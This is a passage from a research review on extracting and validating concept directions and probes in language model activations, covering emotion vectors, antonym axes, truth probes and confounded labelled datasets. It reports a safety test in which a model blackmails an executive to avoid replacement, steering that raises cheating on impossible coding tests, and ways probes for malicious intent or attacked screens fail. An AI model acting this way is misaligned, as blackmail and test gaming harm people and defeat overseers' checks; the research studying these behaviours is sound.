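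In their forced-choice task, the model receives a cue word and 16 candidates, and has to pick the two most closely related to the cue. Over 313 rounds, every other noun appears once as a candidate for that cue. In the free-association task, the model produces five words of its own, and the team repeated this 126 times per cue. Two cues count as similar if they draw similar responses. The team then measured the cosine similarity of the two words' activations and correlated the two kinds of similarity over 500,000 pairs of words. These are the averages over all layers and models:

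| Text around the word | Correlation with forced choice | Correlation with free association |
|---|---|---|
| 50 natural sentences, averaged | 0.35 | 0.14 |
| "What is the meaning of the word …?" | 0.43 | 0.18 |
| Instructions for the forced-choice task | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| Instructions for free association | 0.46 | 0.20 |

The vectors obtained with the two sets of task instructions agreed best with behaviour, and it made no difference whether the instructions matched the task. Making the word the topic of the prompt seems to help. Natural sentences often use a word in passing, and Schiekiera and colleagues suggest that averaging over 50 of them mixes different senses and subjects. The averaged vectors also agreed less with static embeddings and with the activations of other models, so their weakness is not specific to predicting behaviour.

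The surrounding text also changed which layer had the highest agreement. For the three prompts that focus on the word, agreement peaked about 30% of the way through the layers, compared with 72% for natural sentences. Comparing the recipes at a single layer would therefore favour some of them.

Free association and forced choice define similarity behaviourally in different ways, and the difference between the tasks is larger than the difference between prompts. Free association produces thousands of different words, so even related cues rarely share many responses. Forced choice makes the model compare every cue with the same vocabulary.

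A model's forced-choice answers still correlated less with its activations (0.43 on average) than the activations of the other seven models did (0.74). Much of the similarity structure therefore reflects the words themselves, or what language models have in common, and only a small part is specific to one model.

### Ten pairs of opposites

Pairs of opposites can define a direction with a named concept at each end. Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, built 32 axes such as beautiful–ugly and soft–hard, using ten antonym pairs for each. They put every word into four prompts, including "Tell me about {word}" and a request for a definition, and averaged the activations over all tokens and all four prompts. Each axis is the average of the ten differences between paired words' activations, which equals the difference in means between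 the two sets of words.

Kozlowski and Boutyline compared these axes with people's judgements. In a survey, 1,750 Americans had rated 360 words on the same 32 scales, with an average of 24 ratings for each word on each scale. Kozlowski and Boutyline projected the 360 word vectors onto each axis and correlated the results with the ratings. In a model with 3 billion parameters and one with 70 billion, the correlations ranged from just above 0.3 on the weakest scale to above 0.8 on the strongest. The results were similar for all four prompts and when they read only the last token. These checks varied the text around the words, so they don't show how much an axis would change if another researcher chose the ten antonym pairs. Sensitivity to the choice of words was the main problem with word lists in static embeddings.

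The axes also overlap. The top three dimensions accounted for more than 45% of their variation in the small model and more than 33% in the large one, compared with about 9% if all 32 axes were perpendicular and equally important. The overlap affects steering. Kozlowski and Boutyline asked the models questions such as whether they associated "piano" more with "soft" or "hard", and added the beautiful–ugly axis to the activations at the word "piano". Pushing a word towards "beautiful" also changed its ratings on other scales, with larger changes on scales whose axes had higher cosine similarity to the beautiful–ugly axis.

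This spillover is hard to call an error, because people link the same qualities. The cosines between axes closely follow the correlations between scales in the survey. But "beautiful" is also a word of praise, and so are most of its synonyms. As with word lists in static embeddings, a longer list would not remove the praise its words share. A researcher who wants to separate beauty from approval needs examples where the two differ, such as an ugly thing that people love.

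### Stories that never name the emotion

A story can convey a concept without using its name. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, used this to study 171 emotions, from "afraid" to "worthless", in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They built each vector in four steps:

1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote one-paragraph stories about a character who feels the emotion, with 12 stories on each of 100 topics, such as a tenant receiving an eviction notice. The prompt banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms, so the writer had to use actions, bodily sensations, dialogue, thoughts and circumstances.
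2. The team fed the stories back into the model and averaged the activations from the 50th token onwards, because the emotion should be apparent by then.
3. They averaged over all stories for one emotion and subtracted the average over all 171 emotions.
4. They computed the main axes along which activations vary in deliberately unemotional dialogues, enough to cover half the variance, and removed those axes from the vectors. Their main findings held without this step.

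The third step removes whatever all emotional stories share, but it also makes each vector depend on which emotions are on the list. When the team grouped the 171 vectors, 98 fell into clusters for fear, despair or anger, so the average probably leans towards unpleasant emotions. A list with more pleasant emotions would shift every vector by the same amount.

Banning the emotion word from the stories guards against one confound but not others, such as clichés. In the published samples, characters wipe sweaty hands on their jeans when they are nervous, desperate or guilty. Subtracting the overall average can't fully remove a cliché that only some emotions share.

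The team tested the vectors in several ways. The "desperate" vector raised the probability of the tokens "desperate", "urgent" and "bankrupt". This is good evidence of a link to the concept, because the stories were supposed to avoid the word "desperate". In ordinary documents, the vectors scored highest on passages about the right emotion. They also responded to user messages that imply a feeling without naming it, such as one saying that a dog had died that morning. Another test used messages that differed almost only in a number. When the user's dose of the painkiller Tylenol rose to a dangerous level, the fear-related scores rose too, so the vectors could not have been detecting only emotional vocabulary.

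The main axis of variation among the vectors had a correlation of 0.81 with human ratings of how pleasant 45 emotions are. Sofroniew and colleagues consider this a sanity check, since a simple embedding of the emotion words might produce a similar map.

### Steering with emotions

In one safety test, the model plays a company's email assistant and learns that the company will replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early version of Sonnet 4.5 used blackmail in 22% of runs. Adding the "desperate" vector at 5% of the usual activation length raised this to 72%, while adding "calm" at the same strength lowered it to zero. Adding "happy" or "sad" also made blackmail rarer, so unpleasant feelings alone do not explain the effect.

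The team also gave the model seven programming tasks whose tests no legitimate solution could pass. As they raised the steering strength of "desperate" from −10% to +10%, the rate of cheating went from about 5% to about 70%. One transcript from the steered model showed cheating but no sign of desperation, so a judge who read only the text would not have found the emotion.

The evidence on preferences is weaker. The team had the model choose between pairs of activities and converted the choices into Elo ratings, as used to rank chess players. Adding "blissful" to the description of an activity raised its rating by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. But this experiment used a strength of 50%, at which the model's own descriptions of the activities began to drift off topic. At 30%, the model called defrauding elderly people "a delightful and heartwarming activity".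 The preferences may therefore have changed partly because the model's understanding of the activities changed.

These experiments show that steering with the vectors can change behaviour, but not how much desperation contributed to blackmail in the runs without steering. The "desperate" score was, however, higher for versions of the scenario that produced more blackmail. Sofroniew and colleagues say that many other representations are probably involved, and that none of their results imply that the model feels anything.

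### Whose emotion?

A vector from stories about invented characters could represent an emotion in general, an emotion as fiction describes it, or something that governs the assistant's own replies. The painkiller test is evidence that the vector does more than detect descriptions of emotion. In one version, the user feels great and asks for more pills, yet the "terrified" score is higher for the dangerous dose, so the vector responds to what the situation means even when nobody expresses fear.

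To separate the user's emotion from the assistant's, the team wrote user messages that called for a reply in a different tone. Scores at the end of the user's message barely correlated with scores at the last token before the reply (0.11). The scores at that last token predicted those in the reply, with a correlation of 0.87.

The team then built new probes from dialogues in which the human and the assistant each had an emotion chosen independently of the other's. For each emotion, they extracted four kinds of vector, depending on whose feeling defined the label and whose words supplied the activations. The vector for the assistant's anger during its own turns was very similar to the vector for the human's anger during the human's turns, but both were nearly perpendicular to the vectors for the *other* speaker's anger. The pattern was the same when "Person 1" and "Person 2" replaced the human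 and the assistant, so the team found no emotion vectors specific to the assistant.

The story vectors were closer to those for the present speaker, and the two sets gave similar scores on about 6,300 transcripts, with an average correlation of 0.65. On the messages with implied feelings, the two sets agreed much less for "calm" and "loving". "Calm" was one of the vectors that changed blackmail most, so the blackmail result may depend partly on the use of stories.

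Steering with the vectors for the other speaker's emotions often made the model react to those emotions. After a neutral greeting, the vector for the other speaker's anger made the model apologise, and the vector for their nervousness made it offer reassurance. Someone who labelled dialogues "angry" without recording who was angry could easily mix the directions for the two speakers' anger.

The team also defined vectors for emotions that a speaker hides, using dialogues labelled with the hidden emotion. In one, Cameron is desperate after missing a promotion but talks calmly to a colleague. These vectors had very low cosine similarity to the story vectors for the same emotions. They scored highest where people denied or avoided a feeling, as in "I am not angry", and steering with them made characters deny being afraid or desperate. Their effect on blackmail was modest or insignificant. The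 team had been looking for a concealed inner state but concluded that these vectors represent deflecting an emotion.

The team also looked for an emotion that stays active whatever the speaker is talking about. They trained a logistic-regression probe to tell 15 emotions apart, using five kinds of dialogue, including some in which a sad or angry person discusses a neutral topic. Its accuracy on held-out dialogues was between 39% and 83%, compared with about 7% for guessing. But the highest-scoring passages in natural documents had little emotional content, so the probe had probably learned quirks of the generated dialogues.

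The story vectors therefore seem to represent the emotion relevant to the upcoming text, whoever is speaking. During the assistant's turn, that text includes its own reply, so the same vectors can affect what it does. They do not record a lasting mood, though one could exist in a form these probes miss.

### A thousand concepts and their opposites

In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) extended the story method to 1,036 concepts related to AI safety. They paired each concept with an antagonist instead of subtracting an average over many concepts, and argue that only the pair defines a direction.

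In a simplified example with invented numbers, emotions differ only in pleasantness and arousal, with calm at (1, −1), sad at (−1, −1), excited at (1, 1) and angry at (−1, 1). Calm minus sad is (2, 0), a direction for pleasantness. Calm minus excited is (0, −2), a direction for low arousal. Both could be labelled "calm", but their cosine similarity is 0. Subtracting the average of all four emotions from calm, as in the study of Sonnet 4.5, gives (1, −1), which has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each of the other two directions.

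A person wrote one sentence of guidance for each pair. The sentence for "genuine goal pursuit" and "reward hacking" contrasts an agent that solves the problem with one that exploits the scoring system. Two language models then wrote a shared setup and one story for each side, in five languages and ten genres. This produced 1,000 stories for each side of a pair and about 2 million in total, and cost roughly $500. The vector is the difference between the two sides' means, again without the first 50 tokens.

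The text around the stories had little effect on the resulting vectors. The team presented the stories in five formats, such as a user's message or an assistant's reply, and the average cosine similarity between the vectors was 0.92 to 0.97 in the model they report. A story supplies its own context, and the subtraction cancels anything the format adds to both sides.

The number of stories mattered more for the direction than for detection. With eight stories per side, the median AUROC on unseen stories was already 0.81 to 0.93, but two vectors from separate sets of eight had a cosine of only 0.39 to 0.47. With 128 stories, the cosine was 0.91 to 0.93. A rough calculation fits these figures. If each vector is a shared part $s$ plus independent noise whose squared length shrinks as $\sigma^2/n$, then

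$$\cos(v_1, v_2) \approx \frac{\lVert s\rVert^2}{\lVert s\rVert^2 + \sigma^2/n}$$

A cosine of 0.43 at $n = 8$ implies that $\sigma^2$ is about 10.6 times $\lVert s\rVert^2$, so the formula predicts a cosine of 0.92 at $n = 128$. For two halves of the full set, with 500 stories each, it predicts 0.98, slightly less than the 0.994 to 0.995 that Scherbakov and colleagues found.

A flaw that all the stories share stays in $s$ however many stories are added. The team tested for some of these flaws by leaving out one language, genre or story-writing model and classifying the omitted stories. The median AUROC was above 0.99 each time. But all the stories followed the same sentence of guidance, so the test can't show whether another person's sentence for "reward hacking" would give the same direction.

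In a harder test using real text, the team took the highest-scoring passages for each concept from samples of chat logs and web pages, and another language model judged whether they clearly expressed the concept. Every concept had at least one confirmed example in each of three model families, and about nine in ten had at least 64. Confirmed examples were scarcest for specialised programming concepts and for behaviour connected with attacks on a model's safeguards. Because the judge examined only top-scoring passages, the test does not measure how many instances the vectors missed, which someone using them as a monitor would need to know.

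## Sentiment, occupation and malicious intent: labelled examples

A labelled dataset takes account of context, unlike a word list, because someone judges each text as a whole. "Not bad at all" can therefore count as praise. But texts also contain other information that can correlate with the label. Restaurant reviewers who liked the service usually liked the food too, and most nurses in a collection of biographies are women. A probe trained on labels for service or occupation can therefore predict them partly from comments about the food or from the person's gender.

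### A dataset for "ambition"

Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, tried to keep such clues out of their datasets for ambition, investigation, democracy and envy. They built each dataset in four steps:

1. They wrote a definition of the concept.
2. They took one to three sentences from a book as a template. A language model then wrote two new texts with the same structure, one that expressed the concept and one that didn't.
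3. A second prompt had a model relabel every text according to the definition. The team refined this prompt until its labels matched more than 90% of at least 360 labels that people had assigned by hand.
4. They kept only pairs whose two texts had received opposite labels.

In one pair, Jake announces that he aims to reach a million followers this year, and Sarah posts that she needs the followers to see something. Only Jake's text is labelled as ambition. Students labelled the texts by hand, and the team acknowledges that some examples were quite subjective.

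A probe on the last token at the final layer of Llama 3 8B detected ambition with 92% accuracy. But a probe on the average of the vectors that enter the first layer reached 87%, and that average depends only on the tokens in the text, not on their order or context. Most of the labels could therefore be predicted from the choice of words, even though the sentence structure was matched.

### Two perfect scores, one contaminated

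Psychologists have dealt with this problem since the 1950s, because they can't observe intelligence or anxiety directly either. They ask for evidence of construct validity, meaning that a test measures what it is supposed to measure. Convergent evidence shows that the score changes when the concept does. Discriminant evidence shows that the score doesn't depend on some other attribute when the concept is held fixed. Two related concepts may still correlate. A measure of good service can rise with good food across restaurants, but it should be the same for two reviews that praise the service equally, even if they differ about the food.

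Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, applies this to probes and shows with a small example why AUROC cannot supply discriminant evidence. Let $T$ be 1 if a review praises the service and 0 if it criticises it, and let $N$ be the same for the food. The target is service, and food is the nuisance. Now compare the scores $s_1 = T$ and $s_2 = T + 0.5N$:

| Service ($T$) | Food ($N$) | $s_1$ | $s_2$ |
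|---|---|---|---|
| bad (0) | bad (0) | 0 | 0 |
| bad (0) | good (1) | 0 | 0.5 |
| good (1) | bad (0) | 1 | 1 |
| good (1) | good (1) | 1 | 1.5 |

With either score, every review that praises the service gets at least 1, and every review that criticises it gets at most 0.5. Both scores therefore have an AUROC of 1. Changing only the comments about food from negative to positive leaves $s_1$ the same and raises $s_2$ by 0.5.

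A probe can have a high AUROC even when the nuisance affects its score more than the target does, as in $s_3 = T + 1.5N$. Suppose that food and service agree in 90% of the test reviews. The probe misranks a pair only when one review has bad service and good food (1.5) and the other has good service and bad food (1). Each kind makes up a tenth of its class, so this happens in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of comparisons. The AUROC is therefore 0.99, and few researchers would suspect a problem.

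### Changing only the nuisance

Klein measured this effect in two open models, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. For each setting, Klein built training sets of 2,000 texts in which the target and the nuisance agreed in 50%, 70% or 90% of the texts, where 50% means they are unrelated. Klein then trained 70 ordinary probes on each set, varying the layer, estimator and settings.

Klein then edited test texts to change only the nuisance. For the restaurant reviews, crowd workers had already written versions with the opposite opinion of the food. For biographies of surgeons and nurses, a language model swapped pronouns, gendered nouns and first names. For Amazon product reviews, the model added or removed a negation (for example, replacing "doesn't work" with "fails") or a reference to the writer. Two model judges compared each text before and after the edit, and Klein kept the edit only if both accepted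 it.

The table shows how far these edits moved the score when target and nuisance agreed in 90% of the training texts. A shift of 1 equals the average gap between the two target classes. The ranges cover only probes whose AUROC was statistically equivalent to the best probe's, which ranged from 0.966 to 0.998.

| Target | Nuisance | Shift in Qwen2.5 7B | Shift in Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion of the service | Opinion of the food | 0.54–0.83 | 0.25–0.63 |
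| Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 0.09–0.42 | 0.11–0.33 |
| Negative product review | Negation | 0.03–0.12 | 0.02–0.11 |
| Negative product review | First person | 0.11–0.22 | 0.06–0.25 |

For some restaurant probes, rewriting the food comments moved the "service" score most of the way to the opposite class. The most accurate probes also responded fully to edits of the service comments, with shifts of 0.84 to 1.19, so a researcher who looked only for convergent evidence would have missed the effect of the food comments.

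The 90% setting exaggerates the problem for restaurants, where opinions of food and service naturally agree in about three quarters of reviews. With 70% agreement, the most accurate probes still shifted by 0.15 to 0.54 in Qwen and by 0.05 to 0.26 in Gemma. For the biographies, 90% is realistic because 85% of the surgeons are men and 91% of the nurses are women.

The two Amazon settings help to show that the dependence came from the artificial correlation in the training examples. In ordinary reviews, negation is about twice as common in negative reviews as in positive ones, while first-person references are equally common in both. If the probes were relying on an association the model had learned from ordinary language, negation should have had the larger effect. Instead, the median shift was 0.12–0.17 for the first person and 0.05–0.06 for negation.

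Training on uncorrelated examples removed most of the contamination. For the biographies and both Amazon settings, the average shift was then within 0.08 of zero. The restaurant probes still shifted by 0.02 to 0.28 on average in Qwen, and larger individual changes cancel out in that average. The typical edit moved the score up or down by 0.25, compared with 0.06 for swapping neutral words for synonyms, although those swaps were also smaller edits. Klein found that the directions for service and food overlap in the activations, with a cosine of 0.65 to 0.83. Balanced examples can't remove this overlap, so part of the contamination here comes from the model.

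A researcher can partly fix this by choosing the probe that does best on texts where target and nuisance conflict, rather than the one with the highest overall AUROC. For restaurant reviews in Qwen, this lowered the average shift from 0.69 to 0.54, or to 0.34 when the candidates also included probes trained after removing the nuisance from the activations. Both approaches lowered AUROC by about 0.01. They require the researcher to have thought of the nuisance and labelled it.

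The exact sizes are less certain than the pattern. The two judges agreed only poorly to moderately, and they accepted 86 of the 210 restaurant edits, but the probes kept nearly the same order of sensitivity when Klein included the rejected edits. Klein tested only linear probes.

Klein also trained probes for toxic comments on data in which toxicity usually coincided with a mention of Muslims or LGBTQ people. The best probes had an AUROC of about 0.93 on comments with the same correlation. Klein then tested the probes on toxic comments that mentioned neither group and harmless comments that mentioned one. The AUROC fell to between 0.29 and 0.43, so the probes usually ranked the harmless comment as more toxic.

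### Malicious requests without the alarming words

*The Illusion of Intent*, a 2026 workshop paper, reports a more extreme reversal in probes meant to detect malicious intent in requests to a language model. Their AUROC fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 after highly predictive words were removed.

An AUROC of 0.10 means that the probe scored harmless requests above malicious ones in about nine out of ten comparisons. Reversing the sign of the score would give an AUROC of 0.90. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) explains that a probe performs below chance when what it detects is negatively correlated with the test label. For example, a probe for positive sentiment does worse than guessing when used to find negative texts. Without the predictive words, the malicious and harmless requests must therefore still have differed, but in the opposite direction.

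Whether this happens depends on how the researcher removes the words. For example, a probe might score requests only by counting alarming words. If every malicious request contains two, 80% of harmless requests contain one and the rest contain none, the AUROC is 1. If the researcher deletes the words from the malicious requests only, those requests all score 0, so they score below 80% of the harmless requests and tie with the other 20%. A tie counts as half, so the AUROC is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. If the researcher deletes the words from both classes, every request scores 0 and the AUROC is 0.5.

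The abstract doesn't specify how its authors chose the words, which class they removed them from, or whether they retrained the probes. The collapse is good evidence that the probes relied on vocabulary, but it doesn't show that they detected nothing else. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* reports a milder effect for three other behaviours, including sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). Filtering out revealing passages, such as instructions in the system prompt, lowered AUROC by 8 to 38 points.

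In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate published collections of malicious requests from collections of ordinary ones. The probes were more than 98% accurate, but a classifier that only counted words and short phrases was usually above 95%. The researchers then used GPT-4o to replace the harmful content while keeping the structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes recognised only 8–37% of these edited requests as harmless.

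A probe that only counted alarming words would have classified the request about bread as harmless. Wang's probes had apparently also learned the typical phrasing of the malicious collections. When GPT-4o rephrased the edited requests, the probes correctly classified 83–100% of them as harmless. Vocabulary also affected the probes, which wrongly flagged 40–80% of a set of harmless requests containing words such as "kill".

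Both weaknesses are consistent with the training data, in which malicious and ordinary requests came from different collections. A probe that relies on differences in style between the collections fails when the style changes. Probes trained on one collection of malicious questions recognised at most about 15% of the requests in two other malicious collections.

The models' activations do contain some information about harm beyond the wording. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) used XSTest, a collection in which safe and unsafe requests both contain alarming words. Training on these examples made the probes rely less on such words and more on a better signal. They reached an AUROC of 0.88–0.93, compared with 0.73 for the best classifier that used only the text. The gain only partly carried over to OR-Bench, a collection whose harmless requests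 were written differently. The probes' AUROC fell to 0.67–0.84, compared with 0.64 for a text classifier, and at their default threshold they flagged 29–42% of the harmless requests that sounded dangerous.

Labels sometimes mark something other than the intended concept. In *The Probe Detected the Banner, Not the Attack*, a probe on a model that operates a computer separated attacked screens from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.998. But the label recorded only whether the screen contained an overlay that could carry hostile instructions, so the result can't show that the model recognised the instructions as malicious.

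### One image classifier, two photo collections

Researchers who study image classifiers had met this problem earlier. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) explained the same scene-recognition network twice, once using labelled photographs from ADE20k and once using those from Pascal. The concepts that best accounted for the network's "hockey arena" predictions included grandstand, goal and ice rink with ADE20k, but were plaything and road with Pascal. The team also labelled 123 of the network's neurons by the concept that activated them most, and the two collections gave very different labels for 60 of them. One neuron's label was pool table with ADE20k and horse with Pascal.

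The team then trained two vectors for each of 32 concepts, one on each collection. The vectors detected their concepts well, with an average AUROC of 0.92 for ADE20k and 0.88 for Pascal, but the two vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.08. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the vectors differ because the collections have different make-ups. Dogs, for example, appear in 12% of Pascal images but only 0.5% of ADE20k images. The team recommends using labelled images that resemble the network's training images.

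In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) tested how accurate a probe can be when its positive training examples don't contain the concept. They trained an ordinary probe for horses, collected images that it wrongly classified as containing a horse, and used these as the positive examples for a second probe. They repeated this for 148 objects. The ordinary probes had an average accuracy of 81%, and the probes trained on mistakes reached 74%. The average cosine similarity between an object's two probes was 0.62, higher than the 0.44 between the probes for "sink" and "toilet". Much of an ordinary probe's accuracy therefore seems to come from things that tend to accompany the object, at least when each probe is trained on 50 positive and 50 negative images.

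### Recovering the same vector from other examples

A low cosine between the ADE20k and Pascal vectors could also arise because each sample is small or the estimator is unstable. In that case, two samples from the same collection would also give different vectors. Split-half agreement tests for this. The researcher randomly divides one collection's examples in half, computes a direction from each half, and takes the cosine between the two.

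Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, did this for sentiment in English, Hausa and Yoruba. For each language they had 100 pairs of messages on 25 topics, and each pair consisted of a pleased message and an annoyed one. They chose a layer using ten topics and split the other fifteen into halves 100 times, keeping every topic within one half. They also trained a logistic-regression probe at the same layer. These are the ranges over four models, for messages that native speakers wrote:

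| Language | Split-half agreement | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.74–0.87 | 97–100% |
| Hausa | 0.59–0.76 | 77–87% |
| Yoruba | 0.10–0.40 | 63–74% |

In Yoruba, the probes predicted sentiment better than chance in every model, yet directions from different topics could be almost perpendicular. Accuracy shows that sentiment information is recoverable. Split-half agreement measures whether the method recovers the same vector each time. Both fall from English to Yoruba, so they are not independent. The study can't identify the cause of the decline because the languages differ in many ways, including the amount of training data in each.

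More examples might help. If the noise formula from Scherbakov's story experiments holds here, raising the agreement from 0.10 to 0.9 would take about 2,400 pairs in each half instead of about 30. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because the 95% interval for the 0.10 runs from −0.10 to 0.30.

High agreement doesn't guarantee that the vector represents the right concept. When Said and colleagues averaged over all tokens of the Yoruba messages in one model, the layer with the best agreement scored 0.94. But its "sentiment" direction had a cosine of 0.997 with a direction that separated long messages from short ones, so it was reliably measuring length. The researchers excluded every layer where the overlap with the length direction was 0.15 or more.

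The estimator also affects agreement. In the smallest Gemma model, the English difference in means had a split-half agreement of 0.86, while the weights of a logistic-regression probe had 0.52. This comparison somewhat favours the difference in means, because the team chose the layers based on that method's agreement. Still, trained classifiers can detect a concept equally well with quite different weights. Ramaswamy's concept vectors also came from trained classifiers, so some of their disagreement may come from this instability rather than from differences between the photo collections.

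### Accuracy on an untrained model

Chance may be too low a baseline for a probe's accuracy. In *Calibrated concept profiles*, Wilam (2026) tested probes on OpenCoder-1.5B, a small model for writing code. The probes had to distinguish Python syntax, such as the "for" that starts a loop, from the same word in a comment, string or name. Their median accuracy was above 99% on the trained model. On an untrained copy with random weights, median accuracy was 65% for activations between layers and 80% for units inside the layers.

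A randomly weighted network still mixes the vectors of surrounding tokens, so its activations contain scrambled information about the text, which a probe can use. Shuffling the labels doesn't reveal this, because it also breaks the link between text and label. Wilam's probes fell to 50% with shuffled labels even on the untrained model. Abdelwahab and colleagues saw the same drop with their ambition probes. The drop shows that those probes needed a real connection between the activations and the labels, but it doesn't show that the connection depended on anything Llama had learned.

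*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a probe on a randomly initialised BERT, an early language model, that predicted the sentiment of film reviews better than chance. The title refers to a 2009 brain-scanning experiment in which, under a standard analysis, a dead salmon seemed to respond to photographs of people. The paper recommends comparing each probe with one trained on a randomised copy of the network. By that standard, 80% accuracy on the units inside OpenCoder's layers would not be evidence that the model had learned anything about Python.

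## Truth: collections of true and false statements

Truth seems easier to label than ambition or malicious intent, because anyone can look up whether Paris is in France. Researchers therefore started with lists of sentences that are clearly true or clearly false. They hoped that a probe trained on these lists would also detect when a model states something it represents as false.

### Two collections from 2023

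Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, collected 6,084 true and false sentences about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. For the first five topics, they made the sentences from tables. For example, hydrogen's row gives the true sentence "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1", and replacing 1 with 34, a number from another row, makes it false. ChatGPT wrote the scientific facts and their opposites, and two people checked them.

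Azaria and Mitchell expected models to keep track of truth because it helps to predict the next words. After "The sun orbits the Earth", for example, a text may well call this an old misconception. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) later showed that a one-layer model can learn to do this when trained on data in which true statements tend to appear with other true ones, and false with false. The model first memorised individual facts and only later separated true from false along a line.

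Azaria and Mitchell trained a small neural network on the activations for five topics and tested it on the sixth. At the best layer, average accuracy was 71% for OPT 6.7B and 83% for Llama 2 7B, two open models from Meta. On 245 sentences generated by OPT, accuracy was 56–64%, rising to 65–71% when they chose a stricter threshold for "true".

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) wrote simpler sentences from fixed templates, such as "The city of [city] is in [country]", and added negated and combined versions. They defined truth as the correctness of a declarative factual sentence. Their definition excludes insincere opinions, answers to questions, and false statements a user asked for.

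### One sentence and its negation

Affirmative sentences alone can't show which property a probe has learned. The table compares truth with two alternatives.

| Sentence | True | City and country closely associated | True and without "not" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | yes | yes | yes |
| Paris is in Japan | no | no | no |
| Paris is not in France | no | yes | no |
| Paris is not in Japan | yes | no | no |

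The first two sentences have the same labels under all three properties. On the negated sentences, a probe for truth would still have an AUROC of 1, a probe for close association would have 0, and a probe for "true and without 'not'" would have 0.5.

Plausibility, the probability a model assigns to a text, behaves much like association. Marks and Tegmark found that the probability Llama 2 70B assigned to a sentence correlated with its truth at 0.85 for the city sentences but at −0.63 for their negations. After "The city of Paris is not in", the country with the highest probability is "France", which makes the sentence false.

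One test of whether truth probes detect only plausibility used probes trained on non-factual text that ended in either the most likely token or the 100th most likely one. These probes did well on some collections where truth and plausibility coincide, and worse than chance on some where they conflict. Probes trained on true and false sentences generalised better, so they detect more than plausibility.

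Steering separated truth from plausibility less clearly. Marks and Tegmark added directions to the activations of false Spanish–English translations and measured how far the model moved towards labelling them true. In Llama 2 13B, the difference-in-means direction for plausibility moved it 70% of the way, compared with 85% for a direction from city sentences and their negations. Truth and plausibility have a correlation of 0.95 on the translations, so successful steering on them is weak evidence that a direction represents truth.

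### Worse than guessing on "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probes on LLaMA 30B and tested them on negated sentences. Accuracy fell from 81–83% to 37–41% for scientific facts, and from 72–77% to 43–56% for companies. A probe that detected only true sentences without "not" would have called every negated sentence false and been right about half the time. Accuracy on the negated scientific facts was well below that, which suggests that the probes had partly learned something like the association between a sentence's words, regardless of "not".

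Levinstein and Herrmann then added the affirmative versions of the test sentences to the training data, along with negated sentences on another topic. Accuracy on negated sentences rose only to 53–63%. They also trained probes without truth labels, to give a sentence a high score and its negation a low one, or the reverse. These probes were 50–57% accurate, because they had often just learned which sentence contained "not".

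Negated sentences don't rule out every alternative to truth as the property a probe detects. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that a probe might detect whether a sentence is commonly believed or easy to verify online. Researchers can't easily exclude these possibilities, because they can only label sentences whose truth they know.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, responded to the negation failure with a classifier that distinguished simple true and false statements with 94% accuracy. They proposed that two directions carry truth, which can be written in simplified form as:

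$$a \approx \mu + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P$$

Here $\mu$ is the average activation, $\tau$ is 1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, and $p$ is 1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. The general direction $t_G$ works for both forms, while $t_P$ reverses with negation. The difference in means is then $2(t_G + t_P)$ for affirmative sentences and $2(t_G - t_P)$ for negated ones. If $t_G$ and $t_P$ are perpendicular, the cosine between these two directions is:

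$$\frac{\lVert t_G\rVert^2 - \lVert t_P\rVert^2}{\lVert t_G\rVert^2 + \lVert t_P\rVert^2}$$

A training set with equal numbers of both forms cancels $t_P$ and leaves $t_G$.

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) measured how much of the variation related to truth $t_P$ and $t_G$ each explained at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. At layer 7, $t_P$ explained about 0.38 and $t_G$ about 0.1. Treating these shares as squared lengths gives a cosine of about −0.6. At layer 12 both explained about 0.33, which gives a cosine of 0, and in later layers $t_G$ dominated. Consistent with this, probes trained on affirmative city sentences ranked negated ones almost perfectly backwards in layers 4 to 10, but transferred well from the middle layers onwards.

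The choice of layer can therefore make a probe fail on negated statements, but it probably doesn't explain the failure Levinstein and Herrmann found. They used layers 52, 56 and 60 of a 60-layer model, where probes should transfer well by this account. Their older model, more varied sentences or more flexible probes may have contributed.

### Other topics, tasks and models

A 2024 experiment on Llama 2 13B Chat tested transfer more broadly. It used combinations of eight estimators, 18 datasets and ten layers to make about 1,500 probes, and tested each on all the datasets. Among probes from the middle and late layers, 36% recovered more than 80% of the accuracy of a probe trained directly on the new dataset. The best one recovered about 93% on average. These percentages look high partly because random guessing also recovers much of the accuracy. If direct training gives 90% accuracy on a two-way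 choice, a probe with 72% accuracy recovers 80% of it, and random guessing, with 50% accuracy, recovers 56%.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, found that transfer depends on the model. They trained probes on affirmative sentences about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes transferred on none of the topics in Llama 2 7B, on four in Llama 3.1 8B and on all six in Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. However, Bao and colleagues counted any AUROC above 0.5, which is only chance level, as success. They also probed Llama 3.1 8B at layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues found the two components in balance in the model's instruction-tuned version, so probes at a later layer might have transferred better.

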